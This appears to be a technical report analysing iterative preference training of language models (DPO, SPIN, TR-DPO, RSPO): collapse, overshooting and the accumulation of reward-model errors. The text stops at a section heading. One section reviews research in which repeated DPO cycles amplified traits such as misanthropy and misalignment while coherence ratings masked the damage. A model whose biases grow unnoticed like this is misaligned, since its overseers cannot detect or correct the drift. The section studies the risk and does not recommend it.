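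The difference arises because each round multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their scores. If the original model strongly favored the worse answer, one round with a large β leaves that answer more likely, even when training has learned the scores perfectly. Repeated rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as a smaller β, so the better answer gradually becomes the more likely one.

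### A reference that keeps some of the original model

When the reference mixes the latest model, with share α, with π_0, the exact update is

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^α π_0^(1−α) exp(r/β)

Write u_k = log(π_k/π_0), ignoring the constant that rescales the probabilities. The update becomes u_{k+1} = α u_k + r/β. Starting from u_0 = 0,

u_K = (r/β)(1 + α + α² + … + α^(K−1)) = (r/β)(1 − α^K)/(1 − α)

For α below 1, α^K goes to zero and the policy converges to

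π_∞ ∝ π_0 exp(r/(β(1 − α)))

A single round from π_0 with penalty β(1 − α) has the same solution. Equivalently, the partly moving reference converges to the policy that a fully moving one would reach after 1/(1 − α) rounds. The table gives the result for the example at β = 1. Its last column shows how many rounds u_K takes to reach 90 percent of its final value.

| Reference share α | Effective rounds | Equivalent one-round penalty | A | B | C | Entropy | Rounds to get 90% of the way |
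|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.24 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | <0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | <0.001 | 45 |

Setting α to 0.9 prevents exact collapse, since no response's probability ever reaches zero, but with these scores C still gets 99.96% of the probability. The effective number of rounds rises slowly with α at first and then very steeply. Raising α from 0 to 0.05 hardly changes it, while raising α from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

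The same arithmetic applies to the penalties developers use. Liu and colleagues note that two widely used recipes, Zephyr and Tulu 2, set β = 0.1. With a reference share of 0.9, this gives an effective penalty of 0.01, which worked best for their Mistral model but left their Tulu 2 model at 7.86, below the 8.50 it had before any preference training. A share of 0.95 would give 0.005, where the Tulu 2 model broke down. A partly moving reference lowers the effective penalty to these values gradually, which may be gentler, but it has the same target.

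The reference share also limits how rare a response can initially be and still become the most common answer. The earlier model initially gives C one time in a million and A otherwise. At β = 1 and α = 0.8, the final odds of C against A are e^10 in a million, or about 2 percent. C becomes more common than A only if α is above about 0.855.

Stopping a fully moving reference after five rounds gives the same policy as running α = 0.8 to convergence. But once the partly fixed version has converged, further rounds with the same scores don't move the policy further from π_0, so a developer can keep collecting comparisons to improve the estimates. A partly fixed reference also reduces the influence of old rounds. If the score changes from round to round, the score from j rounds ago has weight α^j. Three curriculum stages at α = 0.8 would have weights of 0.64, 0.8 and 1, whereas a fully moving reference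 weights them equally.

### Two penalties in one objective

Another way to keep the original model in play is to penalize distance from both models in every round, by maximizing

E_π[r] − β_1 KL(π‖π_k) − β_2 KL(π‖π_0)

Apart from a constant, the sum of the two penalties equals (β_1 + β_2) times the KL divergence from a geometric mixture of the latest model and π_0, in which the latest model has weight β_1/(β_1 + β_2). The objective therefore has a partly moving reference, with α = β_1/(β_1 + β_2) and β = β_1 + β_2. Since β(1 − α) = β_2, the rounds converge to π_0 exp(r/β_2).

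The penalty on distance from the latest model, weighted by β_1, does not change the limit. With β_1 = 0.9 and β_2 = 0.1, the limit is the row for α = 0.9 in the table. Raising β_1 to 9.9 gives the same limit, but convergence is ten times slower. So a developer can set β_2 according to how much concentration is acceptable and β_1 according to how large a step training can handle.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this structure. Each round rewards responses for beating the latest model's responses, penalizes distance from that model and adds a separately weighted penalty on distance from the original model. The paper also gives the update behind Nash-MD, whose reference is proportional to π_k^(1−ητ) π_0^(ητ), where η is the step size and τ is the weight of the permanent penalty. In this report's terms, α = 1 − ητ, so β(1 − α) = τ, and for a fixed score the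 limit again depends only on the permanent penalty.

Tang and colleagues compared SPPO, a self-play method that penalizes distance only from the latest model, with their own method, which adds a KL penalty toward the original model. They ran three rounds of each on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap between different responses to the same prompt. With SPPO, overlap stayed nearly flat, at 0.751, 0.754 and 0.758. With the added penalty, it fell from 0.747 to 0.730 and 0.691. The model trained with the added penalty also did better on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-corrected win rate of 34.2 percent against 28.5 for SPPO. Tang and colleagues suggest that several kinds of good answer have high probability under the original model, and that the penalty pulls the trained model back toward all of them. Based on the entropy calculation,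 another possible explanation is that the model was still in the phase where variety grows. Three rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

They also report a synthetic example in which self-play without the permanent penalty collapses onto one of several equally good responses. Exact rounds would keep all of them in their original proportions, but estimation errors can account for the collapse. Suppose that in each round the estimated score difference between two tied responses is off by an independent random amount with standard deviation s. Under a fully moving reference the errors add up, and after K rounds the log-odds between the two responses have drifted by about s√K/β. With s = 0.5 and β = 1, a typical drift after 100 rounds is 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. A partly moving reference discounts old errors, so the drift levels off at s/(β√(1 − α²)). At α = 0.9 that is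 1.15, or odds of about 3 to 1. An error that repeats in every round has the same effect as a real score difference, which matters when a learned reward model supplies the scores.

### TR-DPO blends the reference without keeping an anchor

The "trust-region" method behind TRL's blending option has a different limit from a partly moving reference, though the two sound similar. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as TR-DPO, with two versions. The hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ training steps. The soft update sets the reference's weights after every training step to α times the current model's weights plus 1 − α times the previous reference's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead presents the soft update as a moving average applied every fixed number of steps.

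The soft update mixes the current model into the previous reference, and no term brings back π_0. An idealized version makes the consequence clear. Assume that each round is exact and that averaging weights amounts to averaging log-probabilities, which holds for a softmax over fixed features and only approximately for a language model. Each round then multiplies the reference by exp(α r/β), and after K rounds the policy is

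π_K ∝ π_0 exp((1 + α(K − 1)) r/β)

The exponent grows without bound for any α above zero, so the model collapses as it would with a fully moving reference, but more slowly. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, nine rounds bring the example to (0.004, 0.057, 0.939), and later rounds move it further toward C. With a permanent share of 0.5 for π_0, the model would stop at (0.43, 0.32, 0.26). Chen and colleagues cite TR-DPO as the practice that their geometric mixture captures, but the two agree only at α = 0 and α = 1. Setting TRL's blending weight to 0.5 therefore doesn't give the protection against collapse that their theory predicts for a reference share of 0.5.

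In practice, soft updates restrain the model even less, because they happen at every step. A reference that moves halfway to the model each time lags it by about one step on average, so the log-ratio between the two stays close to zero. In ordinary DPO, the gradient from a pair weakens as the model learns to separate the two responses. With a reference this close to the model, the gradient stays near its initial strength, so the learning rate and the length of training mostly determine how far the model moves.

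Gorbatovski and colleagues want to remove some of that restraint, for two reasons. The first is the growing penalty from an old reference, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the stale reference problem. The second is the shape of the loss. For each pair, the curvature contains the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), where s starts at zero and becomes more negative as training separates the responses. The factor therefore falls from 1/4 toward zero, and the loss flattens. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, which shifts probability to responses outside the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the flattened loss makes this shift hard to reverse. Updating the reference returns s to zero and the factor to 1/4.

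In a small artificial decision problem run with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved some probability onto sequences outside the data, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced that probability. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 judged 500 test responses against those of a DPO baseline. Soft updates worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, and a hard update every 512 steps gave a significant improvement on both the dialogue and the summarization data.

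In their most informative comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues matched models by KL divergence from the original. At equal divergence, the trust-region models received higher GPT-4 ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Under exact optimization of a fixed score, every scheme of this kind moves the model along the same path, π_0 exp(a r), and the divergence from π_0 increases steadily along it, so two models at the same divergence would be identical. The advantage must therefore come from something the exact theory omits, such as incomplete training or limited data. The ratings covered only 150 test prompts, which the researchers chose for their provocative content, so the size of the effect on ordinary requests is less certain.

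### Collapse without a fixed score

Chen and colleagues prove that collapse does not require a fixed score. They use the IPO update with reference share α and on-policy share λ:

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^α π_0^(1−α) exp(η P μ_k), where μ_k = λ π_k + (1 − λ) μ_0

As before, P holds the win probabilities. The fixed source μ_0 supplies the off-policy responses.

The theorem assumes that preferences are strongly transitive. This means the responses can be ranked so that, if i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Chen and colleagues also require each response to do strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct scores satisfy both conditions, and so do many preferences that no score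 can represent. Cyclic preferences are not strongly transitive, and the same update can oscillate under them.

The proof follows the log-ratio ℓ between the probabilities of two neighbors in the ranking. Each round gives

ℓ_{k+1} = α ℓ_k + (1 − α) ℓ_ref + η × (lead in average win rate)

where ℓ_ref is the same log-ratio in π_0. Since the fixed source includes every possible opponent, the lead never falls below a positive constant δ, which equals 1 − λ times the smallest lead that any response has over its lower neighbor against μ_0.

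When α = 1, every log-ratio grows by at least ηδ per round, so the top-ranked response's probability approaches 1. Chen and colleagues prove that entropy falls in every round from some point on, which still allows an early rise like the one in the example.

When α is below 1, the log-ratios stay finite, because the lead in win rate cannot exceed 1 and ℓ therefore stays within η/(1 − α) of ℓ_ref in the long run. Every response keeps some probability, but the model can still come close to collapse. According to the theorem, the top response's probability eventually satisfies

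π_k(top) ≥ 1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1)

so it approaches 1 as ηλ/(1 − α) grows.

The λ next to η in this bound should not be there. It comes from a step in the proof that multiplies every lead by λ, which the update rule does not do. Without that factor, the same argument places each log-ratio at least ηδ/(1 − α) above the reference's value in the long run. The concentration therefore depends on η/(1 − α), and λ matters only through its effect on the opponents.

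The bound also omits ℓ_ref, which the proof retains. The bound still holds if the reference gives higher-ranked responses more probability or gives all responses equal probability, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, the fixed source is uniform, λ = 0.5, η = 5 and α = 0.9. Suppose also that the reference gives C a probability of one in a billion and splits the rest between A and B. Under the stated bound, C's final probability would be at least 61 percent. But C's lead over B is at most 0.23, so its log-ratio can rise by no more than 11.6 from a starting value of −20, and C ends below 0.03 percent. Chen and colleagues' parallel theorem for DPO keeps the reference term, so it avoids this problem.

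### Why a more diverse reference does not prevent concentration

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither a more diverse reference nor a more diverse fixed source can by itself prevent long-run concentration, because the influence of any fixed outside source shrinks geometrically over the rounds. The conclusion is correct for strongly transitive preferences, but when α is below 1, their explanation applies to the starting model and not to the reference. The starting model's influence shrinks as α^K. The reference enters again in every round, and its contributions add up to exactly ℓ_ref for any number of rounds.

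A diverse reference fails to preserve variety because it adds a fixed amount to each log-ratio, while the preferences add an amount proportional to η/(1 − α), which can be much larger. With the fixed scores of the running example, α = 0.9 and β = 1, replacing π_0 with a uniform reference would raise C's final share from 0.9996 to 0.99995. The share rises because the uniform reference, though more diverse, removes the original model's bias against C. To hold C to about half the probability, the reference would have to make B 22,000 times as likely as C, which is far from diverse. To keep variety, a developer has to lower α or η.

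The fixed source also has an unexpected effect, since it can make collapse more complete. Suppose B and C tie with each other, but C beats A 88 percent of the time and B beats A 73 percent of the time. These preferences meet the theorem's conditions. Let α = 1 and η = 1, start from an even split and draw all comparisons from the latest model. A is the only opponent that distinguishes C from B, and its share shrinks toward zero, so the model settles at about 56 percent C and 44 percent B. The proof of collapse excludes this case by assuming λ below 1. If half the comparisons come from a uniform fixed source, A keeps appearing as an opponent, so C's average win rate stays at least 0.025 above B's. C's odds against B then at least double every 28 rounds, and C's share approaches 100 percent.

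Sampling from the latest model can also have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on P, shifting the comparisons toward higher-ranked responses widens the gaps that a single round produces. The condition holds, for example, when a few good responses differ moderately from one another and all beat a long tail of poor ones. The gaps also widened in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where C's lead over B was larger when the opponent was C than when it was A. A larger λ can therefore increase or reduce concentration, depending on whether strong or weak opponents best distinguish the leading responses.

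The theorem's conclusions also hold for DPO, with a larger constant. DPO fits Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons even if no true scores exist. Because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, a win-rate lead of δ implies a score gap of at least 4δ. For the same η, the guaranteed growth in each log-ratio is therefore four times as large as under IPO.

### The simulations on human ratings

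Chen and colleagues tested the theory on preferences derived from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, which contains 35,331 model responses with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each of the 7,497 prompts with at least four responses, they chose four. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the win probability to the logistic function of the difference in the two responses' ratings on it. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones. They excluded the remaining third, which fit neither definition.

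For each transitive matrix, they started from a uniform policy, which also served as the fixed reference and the fixed source, and ran the update for 3,000 rounds at different values of α and ηλ. Average final entropy fell sharply toward zero as either α or ηλ increased. Near the onset of collapse, the results varied widely between matrices.

In one of their matrices, the best of four responses beats two of the others 73 percent of the time each and the third 88 percent of the time. With η = 2 and λ = 0.5, solving for the fixed point gives the best response a probability of 37 percent at α = 0, 81 percent at α = 0.8 and 99.97 percent at α = 0.95.

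The main experiment kept λ at 0.5, so ηλ varied only through η. When Chen and colleagues varied the two separately, a larger η lowered the final entropy, but a larger λ raised it slightly. This contradicts the idea that concentration grows with the product ηλ, and it agrees with the corrected bound. Ties may explain the direction of λ's effect. Human ratings are coarse, so two leading responses often have equal ratings on the chosen attribute, and comparisons drawn mostly from the latest model then do little to separate them. In the DPO simulations, too, η had the largest effect on entropy, α had a weaker one, and a larger λ raised entropy slightly.

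Chen and colleagues also replaced the exact win probabilities of one transitive matrix with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. The runs stayed close to the noiseless result at moderate settings, but at aggressive settings, runs from the same matrix collapsed at different times and along different paths.

These simulations update lists of four probabilities and involve no language model, so they test whether realistic preferences meet the theorem's conditions closely enough for its predictions to hold. About two-thirds of the matrices were strongly transitive, but choosing attributes at random may make preferences less orderly than those of annotators who judge overall quality. A developer with a high reference share could approach the same concentration within a few dozen rounds, rather than the 3,000 simulated, because for α = 0.9 and a fixed score, 22 rounds cover 90 percent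 of the distance to the limit.

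## Rounds that compare the model with fixed data or with its own earlier outputs

In the rounds considered so far, an annotator or a program judged which response was better. Some methods instead pair a response from a favored source with one from another source, and always treat the favored source's response as the chosen one. The loss and the KL penalty stay the same, but the score now depends on the two sources. Those sources usually change from round to round, which changes what the rounds converge to.

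### The score that two sources imply

Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution p and the rejected ones from q. A pair with y chosen and y′ rejected then occurs with probability p(y)q(y′), and the reverse pair with probability p(y′)q(y). Among all pairs made up of these two responses, y is the chosen one with frequency

p(y)q(y′) / (p(y)q(y′) + p(y′)q(y)) = σ(log(p(y)/q(y)) − log(p(y′)/q(y′)))

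This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)). Here the formula holds automatically, as long as both sources give every response some probability. Putting this score into the one-round solution gives

π_new ∝ π_ref (p/q)^(1/β)

Training makes a response more likely if it is more common in the chosen source than in the rejected one, and the response's quality matters only through the ratio of those two frequencies. If an excellent response makes up 1 percent of the chosen source and 2 percent of the rejected source, training makes it less likely.

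If both sources stay fixed, so does the score. With a moving reference, the annealing identity then implies that the model converges to the response with the highest ratio p/q. The outcome differs when one source is the model itself.

### Self-play against a dataset

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. It begins with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the example answers are the chosen responses, and the latest model writes the rejected ones. The latest model is also the reference. With p = π_data and q = π_ref = π_k, the general rule becomes

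π_{k+1} ∝ π_k (π_data/π_k)^(1/β) = π_k^(1−1/β) π_data^(1/β)

Chen, Deng and colleagues prove the same formula, writing λ for β. The model stops changing only when π_k = π_data, so the fixed point is the distribution of the example answers. The score log(π_data/π_k) shrinks toward zero as the model approaches the data, and it becomes negative for any response the model comes to produce more often than the data does. A fixed score would instead make the model concentrate on a single response.

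Li, Zhang and colleagues, whose claim about iterative DPO fails, prove a sound result for SPIN. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π_data gives

KL(π_data‖π_{k+1}) = (1 − 1/β) KL(π_data‖π_k) + log Z, where Z = Σ_y π_k(y)^(1−1/β) π_data(y)^(1/β)

For β of at least 1, each term of Z is a weighted geometric mean of π_k(y) and π_data(y), so it is at most the arithmetic mean with the same weights. Those arithmetic means sum to 1 over all y, so log Z is at most zero, and each round multiplies the divergence from the data by at most 1 − 1/β.

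Suppose the model starts at (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for A, B and C, and the data distribution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With β = 1, one exact round produces the data distribution. With β = 2, the model moves to (0.64, 0.25, 0.11), then (0.42, 0.32, 0.27), then (0.30, 0.32, 0.38). The divergences, starting with the initial model's, are 2.02, 0.59, 0.15 and 0.04. They fall faster than the guaranteed halving because KL divergence near the target is roughly proportional to the square of the log-ratio, so halving the log-ratio divides the divergence by about four.

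The convergence depends on sampling new rejected responses from the latest model in every round. If the developer kept using the original model's responses, the score would stay at log(π_data/π_0). In the example, that score is highest for C, which is 50 times as common in the data as in the original model's outputs. Repeated rounds would push C toward 100 percent, although it makes up only half of the data.

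### Overshooting when β is below 1

Let v_k = log(π_k/π_data), ignoring the constant that rescales the probabilities. The update is then

v_{k+1} = (1 − 1/β) v_k

If β is below 1, the factor is negative and the model overshoots, so a response that was too common becomes too rare after one round and too common again after the next. For β between 0.5 and 1 these swings shrink to zero, so the rounds converge for every β above 0.5, although the proof above covers only β of at least 1.

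At β = 0.5 the factor is −1, so the example model alternates between (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.002, 0.038, 0.960) indefinitely. At β = 0.4 the swings grow. C has 99.0 percent of the probability after round one, A has 99.7 percent after round two, and C has 99.99 percent after round three. Cyclic preferences can also make rounds oscillate, but here the target is a single attainable distribution and the steps are too large.

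Averaging the iterates does not help at a fixed β. At β = 0.5, the equal mixture of the two alternating policies is about (0.45, 0.06, 0.48), which gives B far too little. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average iterate of a related algorithm, with an error that shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds. Their theorem assumes bounded scores and a β proportional to √K, so longer runs take smaller steps. They list the lack of a last-iterate guarantee as a limitation.

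Reusing old responses also causes oscillation. From the second iteration on, Chen, Deng and colleagues trained on rejected responses from the two latest models together. Near the data distribution, the score then depends on the average of the last two log-ratios. The threshold for convergence stays at β = 0.5, but with β = 1 the model no longer reaches the target in one round. The log-ratio oscillates, and its swings shrink to about 0.71 times their previous size each round.

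### Why real runs are steadier than the formula

In their SPIN runs, Chen, Deng and colleagues set β to 0.1, well below the threshold, for the first three iterations and raised it to 5.0 for the fourth. At 0.1 the exact factor is −9, so each round, if solved exactly, would leave the model nine times as far from the data as before, on the opposite side.

SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. It used 50,000 of UltraChat's prompts and answers. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16.

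The actual rounds evidently moved the model much less than the exact solution requires. Suppose a round changes each log-probability by g times the score, again ignoring the rescaling constant. An exact round has g = 1/β, and a round that stops early has a smaller g. SPIN multiplies the log-ratio to the data by 1 − g each round, so the model converges for any g between 0 and 2. At β = 0.1, a round that makes 5 percent of the exact change has g = 0.5 and halves the log-ratio. A round that makes 10 percent of the change reaches the data distribution, and repeated rounds that each make more than 20 percent cause a growing oscillation.

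A round can stop early partly because the loss's gradient shrinks as the implicit score gap grows. Example answers and a model's own answers are often easy to tell apart, so the true score gaps between them can be very large. At an implicit gap of 9, the gradient from a pair is about 4,000 times weaker than at the start, so training stalls even if the true gap is 50. Consistent with this, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that SPIN's gradient norm began near 10^4 and soon fell to about 10^−4. The penalty weight β determines how far the model has moved when training stalls. An implicit gap of 9 corresponds to a change of 90 in the difference between two log-probabilities at β = 0.1, but only 1.8 at β = 5.

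The gains over the four iterations were 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points, and Chen, Deng and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limiting point. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised β fiftyfold for the last one. Both changes shorten the steps, so the gains would have shrunk even if the model were still far from the data distribution. Their test of longer training within the first iteration is better evidence for the value of repeated rounds. The score leveled off after about two passes through the data and never reached that of the second iteration, which had new rejected responses and a new reference.

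*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran SPIN on a base Mistral 7B, evaluated it on ten benchmarks, and got less steady results. The average score was 48.42 before training and 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57 after the five iterations. The GSM8K score was 37.7 before training and 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7 after them. These swings resemble overshooting but could equally be noise between training runs, since the averages differ by at most 1.5 points.

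Sampling error explains the instability better than the form of the loss does. Near the target, the true scores are close to zero, so the estimated scores are mostly error, and an exact round multiplies that error by 1/β, which is 10 at the usual setting. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the instability to the loss comparing the two responses in a pair only with each other. They argue that if the model's answer is identical to the example answer, the loss is constant and every model is optimal. This is true for a pair of identical texts but not for the training objective as a whole. When the model's distribution matches the data, two independent samples still usually differ, and the expected loss has a single minimizer, the unchanged model.

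Their alternative, SPACE, trains the model to classify each response separately as real or synthetic. The average score rose in every iteration, to 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and 52.43. The classifier's score is log(π/π_k) with no β in front, so the exact solution is the data distribution, as it would be for SPIN at β = 1. The comparison with SPIN therefore changes both the effective penalty weight and the form of the loss, and a SPIN run at β = 1 would help separate their effects. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) also reports unstable optimization in SPIN. Its method, T-SPIN, adds "historical advantages" that continue to guide training when current advantages vanish.

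*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) proposes mixing the original model back into SPIN's reference, making it proportional to π_k^α π_0^(1−α). By the general rule, the fixed point is then proportional to π_0^(1−w) π_data^w, with w = 1/(1 + β(1 − α)). At β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, w is about 0.95, so the fixed point is almost the data distribution.

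The anchor also makes exact rounds more likely to overshoot. Convergence now requires β above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.67 at α = 0.5 and 1 for a fixed reference. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the model would alternate between π_0 and π_data forever, because each round computes its correction from the latest model's errors but applies it to π_0. If the anchor steadies a real run, that must be because training is incomplete or data is limited.

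### Gains that level off at the data

Supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal target as SPIN, since its loss is also smallest at π_data, but SPIN can do better with limited data. Chen, Deng and colleagues report that one more pass of supervised training on the same answers lowered the starting model's average score from 58.14 to 57.23. Exact self-play against fixed answers cannot take a model past the distribution of those answers, but information from another source can. When Chen, Deng and colleagues trained the final SPIN model further with DPO on 62,000 GPT-4 comparisons, its average score rose by another 0.89 points.

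Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for six iterations using 50,000 UltraChat examples. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 63.2 before training to 65.6, 66.3 and 66.7 after the first three iterations, then leveled off. They think the score leveled off because a fixed imitation target limits how much the model can improve.

The run used SPIF, the paper's own variant of SPIN, with a squared loss. The loss pulls the implicit score β log(π/π_k) toward 0.5 for example answers and toward −0.5 for the model's own answers. With β = 0.001, these targets are log-ratios of +500 and −500. An added regularizer keeps the model closer to the previous round's model. The average after three iterations was 66.7 with the regularizer and still 66.0 without it. Solving each round exactly with such large log-ratio targets would overshoot enormously, so the length of training and the learning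 rate probably determined how far the model moved in each round.

The leveling off is consistent with convergence to the data, but benchmark scores do not measure how close the model is to the data. Scores can also stop rising because more training on chat data no longer helps with the test questions. Supervised fine-tuning reached 64.9 on the same average, and SPIN reached 64.8 after three iterations. SPIF's lead of nearly 2 points over both cannot come from a better target, because all three methods have the same target.

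### Training the model toward its own latest outputs

SPIN uses the latest model's responses as the rejected ones. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues do the opposite, running DPO with chosen responses from the latest model and rejected ones from the initial model. They had in mind users who consistently prefer the newest model's answers, so that each update reinforces whatever habits the model already has.

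With p = π_k and q = π_0, the score is u_k = log(π_k/π_0), the model's accumulated change since the start. If the reference is the latest model, an exact round gives

u_{k+1} = u_k + u_k/β = (1 + 1/β) u_k

If the reference is the initial model, the first term disappears and u_{k+1} = u_k/β. The initial model is a fixed point in both cases, but with a moving reference it is unstable for every β. Even a small deviation grows each round, and the model ends up concentrating on the responses that the first deviation favored most. With a fixed reference, deviations grow only if β is below 1.

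The table collects these rules, with g again standing for the step that a round actually takes.

| Chosen from | Rejected from | Reference | What changes | Exact round | Round with step g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Latest model | Latest model | Log-ratio to the data | × (1 − 1/β) | × (1 − g) |
| Latest model | Original model | Latest model | Log-ratio to the original | × (1 + 1/β) | × (1 + g) |
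| Latest model | Original model | Original model | Log-ratio to the original | × 1/β | × g |
| Latest model | Previous model | Latest model | Size of the last change | × 1/β | × g |

Roe and colleagues used a first round of DPO to give the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B one of four traits, which were superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), misalignment and misanthropy. The chosen responses in that round's 100 pairs came from a set of examples with the trait. Each later cycle trained for one pass on 40 to 160 new pairs, with β from 0.025 to 0.4. After each cycle, GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answers to 12 prompts from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

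When each cycle continued from the previous model, the lucky trait increased in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle, and some runs reached an extreme level. Bliss also increased strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, which was also the reference, the scores mostly stayed level or fell. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

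The exact formula predicts the first result but not the second. It predicts that each cycle multiplies the log-ratio by 11 in the continual setting and by 10 in the restarted one when β = 0.1, and by 3.5 and 2.5 when β = 0.4. Every β in the sweep was below 1, so according to the formula the traits should have grown rapidly in both settings.

Short rounds remove most of the conflict. Each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs, with two pairs per gradient step, so it had only 20 to 80 steps. If g was 0.5, the log-ratio would grow by half in each continual cycle and reach 7.6 times its first value after five cycles. In the restarted setting it would halve each cycle and fall to 3 percent of its first value over the same period. Any g between 0 and 1 produces growth in the continual setting, decay in the restarted setting, and the steady approach to the data that SPIN should show. For a short round, g depends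 mainly on the number of steps and the learning rate, which may explain why the contrast between the two settings held over a sixteenfold range of β.

A g above 1 doesn't explain the plateau in the exceptional run, because it would imply growth in every cycle. A cycle that restarts from the initial model can get only as far as one training run takes it, so the log-ratio can grow only until it reaches that limit.

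Roe and colleagues also tried taking rejected responses from the model two cycles back, while each new cycle continued from the latest model. The score is then the latest change, log(π_k/π_{k−1}), so each round repeats that change, multiplied by 1/β, or by g for a short round. The lucky trait again grew reliably. If g was below 1, the growth should eventually level off, since each change would be smaller than the last. Taking rejected responses from the initial model would instead make the growth accelerate.

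The effect requires the rejected responses. When a model is fine-tuned with supervised learning on its own outputs, the target is its current distribution, so exact training changes nothing. Roe and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning on model-written documents, restarting from the initial model each cycle, strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 runs. When they carried the weights over between cycles, as in the continual DPO runs, they found no significant amplification.

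### Variety and coherence as a trait grows

In every run in which the lucky trait grew under continual DPO, the models' outputs at first became more varied. Roe and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged along a response. They conclude that the trait's growth differs from mode collapse. In the three runs with the weakest penalties and the most data (120 pairs with β = 0.025, and 160 pairs with β = 0.025 or 0.05), the branching factor then dropped sharply after the second or third cycle, and coherence dropped with it.

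When the favored responses start out rare, exact rounds also raise entropy before lowering it. The early rise in branching factor is therefore compatible with eventual collapse, and the runs that stayed varied may not have gone far enough to reach it.

The coherence ratings understated the damage. In a run with the bliss trait, average sentence length had dropped sharply by the fourth cycle and the answers had become strings of short, repetitive reassurances, but the rating fell only slightly. This makes continual DPO the most worrying of the settings Roe and colleagues studied, because a model can acquire a strong bias and still appear to work normally.

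They suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. According to the formula, restarting from the initial model protects against amplification only while g stays below 1. A provider with far more data per cycle could push g above 1, and a trait could then grow even across restarts, up to the maximum strength one full training run can produce.

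## When the reward model is learned and retrained between rounds

In SPIN and continual DPO, the score changes between rounds because the sources of the compared responses change. In ordinary iterative RLHF, people's preferences can stay the same, but the developer fits a new reward model to new comparisons in every round, and each fit contains errors. Each round then optimizes a different imperfect estimate of the same true score. Where the policy ends up depends largely on whether the errors are similar from round to round.

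### The policy follows the sum of the reward models

Let r be the true score and r_k = r + e_k the score that the reward model learns in round k, where e_k is its error. With exact rounds and a moving reference, round k multiplies π_{k−1} by exp(r_k/β) and rescales. The scores therefore add up in the exponent, as they did for the curriculum stages:

π_K ∝ π_0 exp(Σ r_k/β) = π_0 exp((K r + Σ e_k)/β)

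where the sums run from round 1 to round K. Each reward model depends on the earlier policies, because they wrote the responses that annotators compared. The formula holds anyway, since the solution of round k involves only r_k and the previous policy. The scale of the scores matters, so a reward model with scores spread twice as widely counts twice as much.

With a fixed reference, the result is π_0 exp(r_K/β), rescaled, which doesn't include the earlier reward models. Moving the reference combines the reward models into a kind of ensemble. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for general reinforcement learning, where an algorithm repeatedly estimates the long-run reward of each action. A KL penalty toward the previous policy makes the algorithm implicitly average its successive estimates, which also averages their errors. Vieillard and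 colleagues acknowledge that some of the proof's assumptions fail for neural networks.

The sum of K reward models is K times their average, so a single round with the average reward model and a KL penalty coefficient of β/K would also produce π_K. If the reward models' errors differ from round to round, more rounds improve the average reward model but also weaken the penalty.

### Independent errors fade, but shared errors build up

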